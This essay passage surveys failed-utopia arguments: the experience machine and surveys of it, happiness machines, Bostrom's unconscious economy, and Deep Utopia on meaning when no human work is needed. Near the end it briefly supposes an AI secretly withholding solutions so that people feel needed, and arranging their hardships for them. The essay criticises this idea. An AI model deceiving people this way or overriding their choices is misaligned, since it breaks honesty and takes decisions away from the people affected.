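One of Yudkowsky's three imaginary minds has the feelings that go with discovery, love and friendship, but none of the things themselves. Another makes real discoveries and feels nothing. Philosophers have argued about the first kind of life for fifty years, and more recently have surveyed other people's views of it. The second kind is harder to study because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything.

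### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice. While inside, they believe everything is really happening. Anyone may plug in, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

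Nozick is arguing against hedonism. If experience is all that affects how well a life goes, his experience machine offers a better life than almost anyone has now. Nozick expects people to refuse it, and concludes that something besides experience matters to them. Many philosophers took this argument as decisive, and Dan Weijers later listed 28 who had said or implied so.

The refusal does not strictly prove anything about what is good. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that most people might be wrong to care about reality, just as most people might care too much about wealth. He reads the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is worth caring about. If people refuse the machine for some other reason, such as a dislike of change, the argument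 loses much of its force.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing the experience machine. People want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for decades is brave or kind. Finally, they want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up. He then adds a transformation machine, which turns its users into whoever they would like to be, and a result machine, which produces any result in the world that they would have produced. He thinks something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

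In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject with an example that involves no tank. Few parents would want their child to have a very happy life that depended on undiscovered deceptions, with friends who only pretended to admire the child's work and a loving partner who was secretly unfaithful. The child enjoys being loved because he believes that he is loved, and he wants the belief to be true. Nozick also denied that contact with reality is good only because people want it. If he is right, a designer could not make losing that contact harmless by creating people who did not mind losing it.

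He had no objection to short visits to the machine. He also objected less to a machine in which everyone shared one illusion than to one in which each person was alone, though he still objected to both. Contact with reality therefore seems to come in degrees. People who meet real friends in a virtual world, and know that it is virtual, have given up much less than someone alone in a tank.

### Happiness machines

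Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same question to a whole civilisation. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings that live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. At present, they argue, the three main accounts of wellbeing have similar practical implications, because money, education and health benefit people on all three, and things like friendship usually also feel good. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings could produce bliss without friendship, or satisfy every desire of beings who felt very little.

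On an objective-list account, a future of happiness machines may lose almost everything of value, since pleasure is at most one item on the list. A hedonist would think it close to ideal. On a preference-satisfaction account, its value depends on what the machines want. If their designers gave them no wants except to go on as they are, this account implies that nothing is wrong with their lives. It also implies that moving a person who wants a real life into a tank is bad, but that doing so is acceptable for the minority who would like to go.

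A happiness machine may have no beliefs about the world, so it need not be deceived. Nozick's example of the deceived child therefore doesn't apply to it, and the objection to such a machine has to rest on the knowledge, relationships and growth it lacks.

Kelly Inglis tested something very similar in 2021. She described a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that people should try to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes. Buscicchi suspects that some participants imagined the state as boring or disgusting, although it would by definition be neither. He also thinks that a question about everybody invites moral judgements, which are not evidence about what is good for each individual. That second doubt matters if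 the experiment is meant to refute hedonism, but it matters less here, because the dispute about failed utopias is over whether the future as a whole is good.

### Leaving a machine you are already in

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking whether people would leave a simulated life. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24.

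The first group learned nothing about their real lives, and 54% chose to leave the machine. The second group learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50% chose to leave. The third group learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and only three students (13%) chose to leave. In another version, which stressed that life outside was nothing like the life participants knew, 59% preferred to stay.

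If people refuse Nozick's machine only because they value reality, a large majority should have wanted to leave it. De Brigard attributed the difference to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In a later chapter in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions risk aversion. Both explanations predict that people will tend to stay wherever they think they are.

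The experiment is weaker evidence than some summaries suggest. With groups of 24, percentages near 50% have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also compares people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave De Brigard's, but in that group's scenario, leaving meant going to prison. Someone who valued reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The fairer comparison is with the 54% who would leave in the group told nothing about life outside.

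### How much of the refusal is attachment to the present

De Brigard's scenario replaces one bias with another, because the machine is now the familiar option. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) looked for a version that favoured neither side. In August 2012 he surveyed first-year students in two marketing and two philosophy classes, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment, such as that the machine might break down.

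Weijers's preferred version is about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. The 77 students had to say which would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside the effects on other people, and about 55% chose the machine.

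Acceptance was nearly 40 points higher than for Nozick's original, but status quo bias accounts for only part of the difference. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of a 40-point gap to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past evenly between reality and the machine. Only the last step directly isolates status quo bias, and its effect varied between surveys. In the 2011 surveys, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past, compared with 48% of 93 for a stranger without one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. In the 2012 surveys, the same step seems to have made almost no difference.

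People choosing for a stranger may also be less attached to the present, because they have no stake in the stranger's current life. If status quo bias accounts for all of both 12-point steps, it explains about 24 points of the 84% refusal rate for Nozick's machine, which is less than a third of the refusals.

Even this part may not be a bias. Basil Smith, who criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011, argued that people who leave the machine lose the friends and home they know, and that it is reasonable to want to keep them. In his own survey of a more varied group of people in two countries, 71% gave the answer that favoured staying when leaving meant starting life again.

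Weijers then recruited adults in the United States online to test how much relationships matter. One group of 140 read an offer of a permanent place in a machine that contained improved copies of everyone they liked but no other real people, and 42% thought they should accept. A second group of 101 read that their friends and family had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% thought they should accept. Many people apparently want to stay in reality to be with particular people. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that people matter more than reality, but leaves open whether the wish to keep existing relationships is a bias.

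Judging by these figures, a society could move into such machines even if most of its members would refuse at first. A large minority would enter while their friends were still outside, and each person who entered would give others one less reason to stay out. No one would have to be forced or deceived. However, answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how people would make so large a decision.

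People also care how the machine affects their view of the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered participants a machine, 29% accepted, but 53% accepted a pill that produced the pleasant experiences. Buscicchi objects that the pill tests something else, because people who take it still see the world as it is and only feel better about it. That is a fair objection to treating the result as evidence of bias. The gap between the two acceptance rates also suggests that many people mind a false world more than artificial pleasure.

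Most philosophers also refuse the machine. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 13% of 1,642 said they would enter it or leaned that way, and 77% said they would not. Philosophers seem to make the same mistakes as other people despite their training. Löhr found in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) that they were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of the scenario. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople misread or ignored part of the scenario. Some philosophers said they could not leave a husband or a son, although the question was only about their own good.

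### When both lives are equally pleasant

Weijers's stranger had to give up a great deal of pleasure to live in reality, so someone could value reality and still advise him to enter the machine because they valued the extra pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally long and equally happy. In the new scenario, a man named Boris had to start a new life either way, so neither option would preserve his present one. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

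Buscicchi calls it a serious mistake that participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. However, Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 would have preferred such an option. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself. People who thought the lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

A harder objection to answer is that even a person who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose reality if it is no less pleasant, because there is a 1% chance that reality is worth having. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it cannot show how much. Measuring that requires asking people to trade reality against pleasure, and their answers then depend on how much pleasure they would give up and whom they would leave behind.

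### The hedonist reply

Hedonists deny that the people in the machine have lost anything. Those people feel loved and proud of their work, and none of them misses the real world. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that outsiders confuse how well a life goes for the person living it with how much good it does for others. A real scientist's discoveries help other people, so her life may be morally better than a life in the machine that feels exactly the same, without being better for her. Matthew Silverstein argues that the desires that seem to conflict with hedonism develop out of a desire for pleasure. People might learn to value truth and achievement because these usually make life more pleasant, and continue to value them even when they bring no extra pleasure.

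Either explanation could be right, but each has a weakness. The parent who does not want their child to be deceived is thinking about the child, and would probably feel the same if the child's work were useless to everyone. Silverstein's account relies on unconscious motives, since people who refuse the machine knowingly choose less pleasure.

Hedonists can also make the opposite objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if only conscious experience matters, a future full of striving, understanding and friendship might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines. Suppose that the resources for one rich human life, with 10 units of happiness, could instead produce 1,000 units in happiness machines. By a standard that counts only total happiness, a future that chose human lives would give up 99% of the value, even though its people would be living well.

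The example is difficult even for people who reject hedonism. Someone who valued the knowledge and love in the human life at 20 units, twice as much as its happiness, would value the whole life at 30, still far below 1,000. To prefer the human life, they would have to value those other goods at more than 990 units, or think that additional bliss on its own adds less and less value, or that bliss is worth little without the goods that normally accompany it. Rowland did not ask participants to accept any of these claims.

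Hedonism alone also doesn't support the charge of waste, because it doesn't imply a duty to create as many happy beings as possible. A hedonist could be content with a moderate number of happy people who climb mountains and write novels. They would have reason to convert the resources into happiness machines only if they also thought that additional happy beings make the world better.

The case for happiness machines depends on the machines feeling something. If their designers were wrong to think they did, the future would contain neither bliss nor achievement.

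### An economy without anyone in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how consciousness might disappear from an advanced civilisation. Evolution produced humans from much simpler organisms, but he argues that this doesn't guarantee it will keep producing things worth valuing. Competition favours whatever survives and spreads, which may not always include minds that enjoy their lives.

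His example begins with uploads, human minds scanned in detail from the brain and run as software. An upload can change its own parts far more easily than a person can. If it needs arithmetic or good prose, it can hire a specialised program instead of keeping those abilities itself. Later it may hire others to manage its affairs and make its decisions. Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient and, in a competitive economy, would gradually lose ground to those that bought in what they needed.

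After enough of this, the most productive combinations of programs might no longer resemble human minds. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a human mind fit together, and the new combinations lack that structure, consciousness will disappear without anyone having decided to remove it. The economy could keep growing and producing discoveries more complex than any today, but there would be nobody whose welfare mattered. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares such a society to a Disneyland without children.

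Given today's AI systems, Bostrom's scenario does not require uploads. If firms replace human workers with AI systems that feel nothing, the share of the economy run by conscious beings can shrink from the start. This does not cause the harm Bostrom describes as long as humans own the machines and spend the proceeds on their own lives. The danger arises if the machines also gain control of resources.

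If conscious minds grow their wealth slightly more slowly than unconscious ones, this eliminates them only if resources are limited, so that the faster-growing group can outbid them for the energy and space they need to survive. Suppose that conscious minds start with 99% of an economy and that their part grows by 4% a year, while the unconscious part grows by 5%. The two parts are equal after about 480 years, and after 1,000 years conscious minds have only 0.7% of the economy, but they are far richer than when they began.

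The argument also assumes that unconscious systems can do valuable work at least as efficiently as conscious ones. Nobody knows whether they can. Evolution produced conscious animals, which may mean that consciousness helps with something difficult, or only that it comes with the kind of brain evolution could build. If every sufficiently intelligent system is conscious, competition will not remove consciousness, though it might still remove most of what makes life enjoyable. Bostrom considered that possibility too, in a scenario where minds remain conscious but work all the time, because play, art and idle conversation no longer help them compete. He thought preventing either outcome would probably require coordination across the whole civilisation.

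Most views of wellbeing count an economy in which nothing is conscious as an absolute failure, but some versions of the preference-satisfaction account may not. If a system can have goals without being conscious, and achieving them is good for it, the economy might contain a great deal of wellbeing.

### Why people might not notice

A society without consciousness has no people to be safe and rich, so it does not strictly fit the definition of a failed utopia. As it developed, however, it could look like a great success. Output would rise and disease would vanish. Uploads might report that they were happier than before, and would remember their human lives. They would make the same reports whether or not they were conscious, because an upload copies whatever in the brain produces such reports.

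Philosophers disagree about whether the people who uploaded would have survived. In the PhilPapers survey, 27% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives the replacement of the brain by a digital copy, and 54% thought the person dies. The survey also asked whether at least some AI systems are conscious. Only 3% said yes for the systems of 2020, and 82% said no. For future systems, 39% said yes and 27% said no, with the rest undecided or giving some other answer. These answers predate ChatGPT, so they are not a reaction to chatbots that talk fluently about their feelings.

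Scientific theories of consciousness do not yet settle the matter. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published in *Nature* a test of two leading ones on 256 people. Global neuronal workspace theory links consciousness to the broadcasting of information throughout the brain, and integrated information theory links it to the way a system's physical parts affect one another. The results contradicted important predictions of both. The theories also have different implications for a city of uploads. A program could in principle broadcast information in the right way, so the uploads could be conscious according to global neuronal workspace theory. Integrated information theory implies that they would have almost no consciousness if they ran on ordinary digital computers, whatever the program.

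In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed working with this uncertainty by checking whether an AI system has features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. The method is informative only if running the right computations can be enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued the same year that it probably isn't enough, and that consciousness may depend on being alive. If he is right, a machine could have all of these features and feel nothing.

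Behaviour is an even less reliable test. Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), warns that many users will believe they are talking to a conscious being because language models imitate people so well. He also thinks AI systems might be conscious in ways very unlike humans, which their conversation would not reveal. A model that has learned from millions of descriptions of joy and pain can describe both convincingly whether or not it feels them. Training it to deny having feelings would remove the descriptions without providing any better evidence.

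Unlike most disasters, the gradual replacement of conscious beings by unconscious machines would leave no victims who could complain. The remaining conscious beings might notice their numbers falling, but they would have no reason to worry if they believed their successors were conscious too. A society could protect itself without settling whether machines can be conscious by reserving enough resources for humans and other animals, whose consciousness is much less in doubt. If machines can be conscious, the drawback is that some of those resources could have supported happy machines instead.

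## Life when nothing people do is needed

A society could keep its people conscious and in touch with reality and still leave them with nothing useful to do. AI systems might grow the food, treat the sick and prove the theorems, all better than any person could, while people spent their days as they liked. Many people who would gladly accept such a life suspect it would lack something, because nobody would need them for anything.

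Bostrom (2024) examines this suspicion in *Deep Utopia*, a book written as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, whom students keep interrupting. He assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well. In the resulting "solved world", people can reshape their own bodies and minds, and human effort serves no practical purpose, a condition he calls post-instrumental.

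People in a solved world may still have wishes that cannot all be satisfied. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom imagines two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can give it to both of them. Neither can get a bigger yacht by working, because AI does every job better and more cheaply. People may therefore want a great deal and still have no practical reason to make an effort.

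### Living without a job

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". A few jobs might survive because customers insist on a human priest or nurse, but most people would live on income from capital or on public payments. He considers this problem relatively superficial and proposes addressing it with a leisure culture, which would prepare people for art, sport, nature, conversation and other unpaid pursuits. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of such cultures.

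Wealth alone has not produced a leisure culture. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer within a hundred years and would hardly need to work. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom guesses that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then. They have spent most of their extra wealth on consumption, some of it to keep up with the neighbours.

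*A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang, Burchell and colleagues, 2019) used surveys that followed more than 70,000 working-age people in Britain. When people without paid work took a job of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Some of the drop may be because people whose health is improving find jobs more easily. But if one day's work a week does as much good as five, people probably benefit more from having a recognised place among others than from the work itself.

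*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found in German survey data that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. Their satisfaction rose substantially when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job reported little change on average. The paper suggests that retirement helps unemployed people because they no longer break the social rule that adults should work.

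These findings are mildly encouraging, because there would be no such rule to break in a society where nobody had a job. But we can learn very little from them about a world where nothing people do is needed, because retired people have careers behind them and live among people who work. Many look after grandchildren or run local clubs, and nobody else would do these things if they stopped. Researchers have never been able to observe a whole society whose members have nothing useful to do. A measure of life satisfaction also cannot settle whether satisfied people lack something important.

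### When even self-improvement takes no effort

Someone who loses a job to a machine today can still get fit or learn Italian, but only through their own effort. In a state of deep redundancy, almost no human effort is needed, even for self-improvement. As Hammerton recounts, Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep and AI that adds knowledge and skills by editing the brain. People could still jog and attend Italian classes, but they would no longer need to do so to be fit or speak Italian.

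Bostrom applies the same reasoning to raising children. A robot nanny might respond to a child better than any parent could. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* explains that every instance of what he calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would then do the child some harm. A mother who insisted on putting her son to bed herself would give him a worse bedtime for her own sake.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, the hard shell that holds its soft parts in shape. People have always had to earn a living and look after their health, and these tasks organise their days and form much of their character. He asks whether people without them would become contented blobs of pleasure or find structure in something else.

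The worry about purpose can be set out as a short argument:

1. A life is meaningful only if the person's efforts make a valuable difference to the world.
2. In a solved world, nobody's efforts make a valuable difference, because AI would achieve the same result or a better one without them.
3. So nobody in a solved world has a meaningful life.

Given this conclusion, a solved world is a failed utopia only if a lack of meaning also makes a life much less valuable, whatever else the life contains.

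Whether people in a solved world can make a difference depends largely on what counts as making one. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient while an equally good colleague is free to operate. If making a difference means that the patient would otherwise have died, she has made none. Neither have most people in ordinary jobs, whose employers could have hired someone about as good, yet few people would conclude that all these lives lack meaning. If making a difference only means bringing about a good result, the surgeon has made one, but so has a man in a solved world who cooks dinner for his neighbour.

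The argument therefore requires a sense of "needed" between these, probably that some human had to do the work. The patient needed a human surgeon, though not this particular one, while nobody in a solved world needs a human cook. That would be a real change in humanity's position as a whole, but it is less clear why it should decide whether one person's life has meaning.

### Meaning without being useful

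Bostrom denies that a meaningful life has to make a difference. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would fail this test. But he thinks a virtuous person can also be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a solved world would offer better opportunities for this than the present one. He asks why loving and appreciating the good should not be enough.

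A bedridden woman who can no longer help anybody may still love her family and delight in music and in her friends' successes. Few people would call her life meaningless, which supports Bostrom. A defender of Metz could answer that her life now takes some of its meaning from the decades she spent doing things for these people. Someone born into a solved world would have no such history. Bostrom also offers his own theory, which allows for meaning of this kind, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

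People who find this answer too passive often turn to games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but her goal is to get it there with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would not achieve that goal. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. Anyone in a solved world can create it by adopting a goal and ruling out the easy ways to reach it.

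Suits imagined a world where machines grant every wish, and concluded that playing games there would be the ideal of existence. By his definition, nearly everything people did there would count as a game. A woman who built her own house would be playing a game, since she could have had a better house at once by asking. The philosopher John Danaher draws on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that people should hasten the end of human work, because most work is bad for most people, and look forward to a life built largely around games.

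Christopher Yorke argues that people in utopia, with endless time, would tire of games they can solve, like noughts and crosses, and of games of pure chance, and eventually even of games of pure skill, like chess. He concludes that nobody today can say what the games of utopia would be like. But a game solved by a machine could remain unsolved for human players, who may be unable to remember or follow the solution, and people could keep inventing new games.

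In his *Book Review* of Bostrom's book, the writer Scott Alexander argues that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training plan exactly how much they would lift in two years, the sport would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. If people could buy better bodies, the richest competitor might win, and athletes would mostly argue about what counted as an unfair advantage. This is a serious problem for competitive sport but less so for private challenges, since a woman who knows she can finish a marathon in about four hours still has to run it.

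People can still enjoy a game after machines have beaten the best human players. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to a computer in 1997, and chess has since become more popular than ever. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to an AI, saying that even if he became the best human player, he could never be the best. Both reactions make sense. Lee wanted to be the best at Go, and no rule about which methods players may use could give him that, whereas most chess players had never been the best and played for other reasons.

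Suits himself had doubts about whether games would satisfy people. Near the end of the dialogue, his characters consider that most people may not think life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. Golfers today play on their days off, in lives that also contain serious obligations, so golf's appeal to them is weak evidence that a person could happily do nothing else for centuries.

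### What only one person can do

If a man has promised to visit his mother, a machine can deliver flowers to her but can't keep the promise for him. When something is good partly because a certain person does it, no other person or machine can provide it, however capable. This counts directly against the claim that human effort would make no difference in a solved world.

The Independent reports that Bostrom describes "five rings of defence" against futility. One is sociocultural entanglement, which includes caring for someone you love and making them a gift by hand to express your feelings. A robot could make a more beautiful bowl than you could, but its bowl would not express what you feel. Alexander adds religious and family duties from Bostrom's book. People can't have a robot go to church for them at Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil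 her hope that they will remember her. In Yudkowsky's story, Stephen's promise to Helen was a good of this kind, because the AI could give Helen a more suitable husband but could not keep Stephen's promise for him.

Bostrom also considers purposes that people create for one another. One person could pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a reason to climb it. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers a more natural version, in which an athlete competes in something like the World Cup for a community that cares about the result. The pledge seems contrived because the person who made it could cancel it. By contrast, a mother who would be hurt if her son never visited did not choose to feel that way to give him something to do.

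In a solved world, a mother who is hurt when her son doesn't visit might be able to remove her disappointment by having her mind edited. His visits would then be one more thing she could do without. She might well refuse, because she does not want to become someone who doesn't care whether he comes. But purposes that depend on people wanting things from each other would last only if enough people made the same choice and kept those wants, even though machines could remove them.

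People might also stop wanting human company simply because they prefer talking to an AI. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, mentioned a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who no longer feels this way about all of her friends. An AI that gives better advice can replace all of them if she mainly wants good advice, but not if she wants to know that a particular person cares enough to listen.

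Agatonović (2025) argues against Bostrom that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically tied to work. If work means employment, this implausibly excludes children and most retired people. If it means effort toward something worthwhile, then keeping a promise or observing a fast counts as work, and people in a solved world could do some of it, though it is much less certain that there would be enough to fill a very long life.

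### Whether other goods make up for the loss

Many people accept that life in a solved world would have less purpose but think it would still be better than life today. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that getting rid of all the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough on its own to prefer such a world. He adds that people could also feel pleasure far beyond anything they feel now, which he thinks many critics dismiss too quickly, and suggests combining it with the contemplation of beauty, truth and goodness.

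The philosopher Harvey Lederman reaches a similar conclusion with more regret. In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he describes fits of dread at the thought that everybody may one day lose their job. He starts with reassurances from the heads of two AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and seen no purpose in a well-fed technological society. Sam Altman of OpenAI grants that future jobs may look "fake" to people today, as today's jobs would to a subsistence farmer, but has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them.

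These comparisons are good evidence that people are poor judges of lives unlike their own, but weaker evidence about a solved world. When farming replaced hunting, and offices later replaced farms, people still had to work to meet one another's needs, which they would not have to do in a solved world. Altman's remark is also about how the jobs will feel, and work can feel important without being important, as it would for someone in Nozick's experience machine.

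Lederman asks which goods people would lose. He no longer thinks it matters to be the first to discover something, though he grew up thinking of discovery as one of the great prizes of life, and a scarce one because each thing can be discovered first only once. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still relieved enormous suffering on Earth. A discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the understanding and joy it gives the person who makes it.

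By this reasoning, Fleming's life was good because he met a need. Lederman accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that losing the chance to do so would be a real loss, but he thinks something could make up for it. He argues that most work is much less noble than its defenders suggest, citing the young Chinese who took up "lying flat", or doing as little as possible, after a former factory worker praised it online in 2021. He also finds it narcissistic to lament the end of other people's disease and hunger because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

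Lederman compares his feelings about a world without needed work to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for each stage of preparing chestnuts, which people there once depended on for food. Young people now drive to the high pastures and buy their chestnuts in shops, and the words are dying out. The loss is worth grieving, yet even the old do not want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks a world without needed work could likewise be much better overall, though people who remember the old one would still have reason to mourn it.

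Lederman also expects to lose the feeling that he plays a small part in a shared human effort, which is harder to replace. He has that feeling today because he can follow enough of science and art. If superintelligent systems took over these projects, their work might be as incomprehensible to him as his own is to a cockroach, a comparison he borrows from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. People could go on learning, and Lederman thinks some understanding is worth having even if a machine reached it first, but they would be learning about a project that was no longer theirs.

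He and Bostrom both judge that the gains would outweigh the losses, but neither provides a way to check. Hammerton makes this criticism of Bostrom, who suggests that rich experiences could make up for a lack of meaning but does not defend an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life against each other.

Suppose a good life today contains 10 units of enjoyment and a life in a solved world contains 60. If the value of being useful adds to the value of enjoyment, the solved world is better unless being useful adds more than 50 units to a life today, five times as much as all the enjoyment in it. If the two values multiply, as in the earlier example with two goods, a life without any usefulness is worth nothing, however pleasant it is. Multiplying seems far too harsh, because it would make many happy childhoods worthless, but rejecting it does not show that being useful is worth less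 than 50 units.

People from different cultures might also weigh these goods very differently. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom considers what would satisfy people like himself, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in other times prized. Hanson expects the values of future beings to change as much as their technology. Lederman, who partly agrees, suspects that his attachment to achievement comes from his upbringing and that his grandchildren's generation will not share it.

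If so, the loss might fall mainly on the people who live through the change. Their successors' contentment would not settle the matter, however, because their wants could be adaptive preferences, shaped by the circumstances they approve of. People who can't imagine a good life without a career could have adaptive preferences too.

A solved world could also lack something important and still be as good as any achievable alternative. If people can be useful only when others have serious needs, every possible world must give up either some wellbeing or some usefulness. A solved world would fall short only if a better balance were achievable, such as one where AI solved most problems and deliberately left some to people.

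### Leaving problems unsolved on purpose

In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), the psychologist and philosopher William James describes visiting a town that seemed to have solved its problems, the assembly grounds at Chautauqua Lake in New York State. It had many thousands of people, a college, daily lectures, a chorus of 700 voices and every kind of sport, and no poverty, crime or drunkenness. James came for a day and was so charmed that he stayed a week, but when he left he was astonished to hear himself say "Ouf! what a relief!" He decided that the place lacked strenuousness and danger, and that people need to see a struggle going on.

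James soon changed his mind, though people often quote his relief as evidence against utopias. On the train to Buffalo he saw a workman high up on an iron structure, and realised that he had been longing for heroism as a spectator while ignoring the courage in ordinary labour. He then reflected that most hard labour is miserable, and that nobody admires it merely because it is hard. He concluded that a life has significance when a person pursues an ideal with courage and endurance, and thought no change in outward conditions would remove the chance to do so.

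This conclusion is more hopeful about a solved world than his first reaction, because people could still choose difficult ideals. But the workman near Buffalo was in danger because somebody needed the structure, not because an employer wanted to give him a chance to be brave. In a solved world, every danger and difficulty would exist because someone had chosen or allowed it.

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that some difficulties are worth keeping because some activities are valuable as processes, so it matters whether a person makes a real effort and has a real chance of losing. If the point of a computer game were to collect gold and experience points, making it easier would always improve it, and the best game would be a screen that permanently displayed "YOU WIN". He would rather replace low-quality work with high-quality work than abolish work altogether.

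He makes an exception for goals whose result matters more than the pursuit. A scientist might spend 20 years looking for a cure for cancer, and gain skills and friends along the way. If an alien superintelligence then offers her a cure for 30 dollars, she should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any enjoyment she gets from the search. By the same reasoning, an AI should not leave a disease uncured to give doctors a purpose. The patients would suffer for it, and a doctor who knew they had been left ill for her benefit could hardly feel proud of her work.

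Leaving a mathematical puzzle unsolved would do much less harm, if nobody's health or safety depended on the answer. The puzzle would still be a real challenge in the sense that it would be as hard as before and a mathematician could fail to solve it. If the AI had not worked out the answer, she could be the first to find it. But nobody would need her to, because anyone could ask the AI for the answer. She would be like a climber on Everest who could have taken a helicopter. Climbers don't regard their ascents as fake for that reason, though they also don't claim that anyone needed them to reach the top.

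Discovery is harder to preserve as a human pursuit than climbing, because one person can end the search for everyone by asking the AI for a proof and publishing it. A climber who takes a helicopter to the summit leaves the mountain as it was for other climbers. To keep some questions open, people would have to agree not to ask the AI about them, or have it refuse to answer. Someone who cared only about knowing the truth would be worse off under either arrangement.

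Bostrom briefly mentions places where utopia is suspended, and Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in Bostrom's book. A climber in such a zone could really die, because no machine would rescue her. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. Always letting her call for help would remove much of the risk she came for, but refusing would mean leaving her to die while she begs for rescue. He also wonders whether people might enter a simulation and live as Napoleon with no memory of their real lives. The dangers would feel real to them, but they would lose contact with reality.

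If an AI secretly withheld solutions so that people would feel needed, they would believe something false about their own importance, like the child in Nozick's example whose friends only pretend to admire him. If people knew about the restriction and agreed to it, it would be more like a rule of a game. The men on Mars in Yudkowsky's story know why they have to rebuild their technology, and the work matters more in practice than any game because they can't reach the women without it. But none of them agreed to it, and an AI that arranges people's hardships for their own good makes a decision they might have wanted to make themselves.

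## Being well cared for without being in charge

In many imagined futures, machines make every large decision well, and people live in safety and comfort. Even if an AI leaves people a few problems to solve, it has still decided which ones they get. Some writers think these people would lack something important even if they were busy, happy and fully aware of their situation. What they would lack depends on how the machines treat them.

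### The humanoids and the Minds

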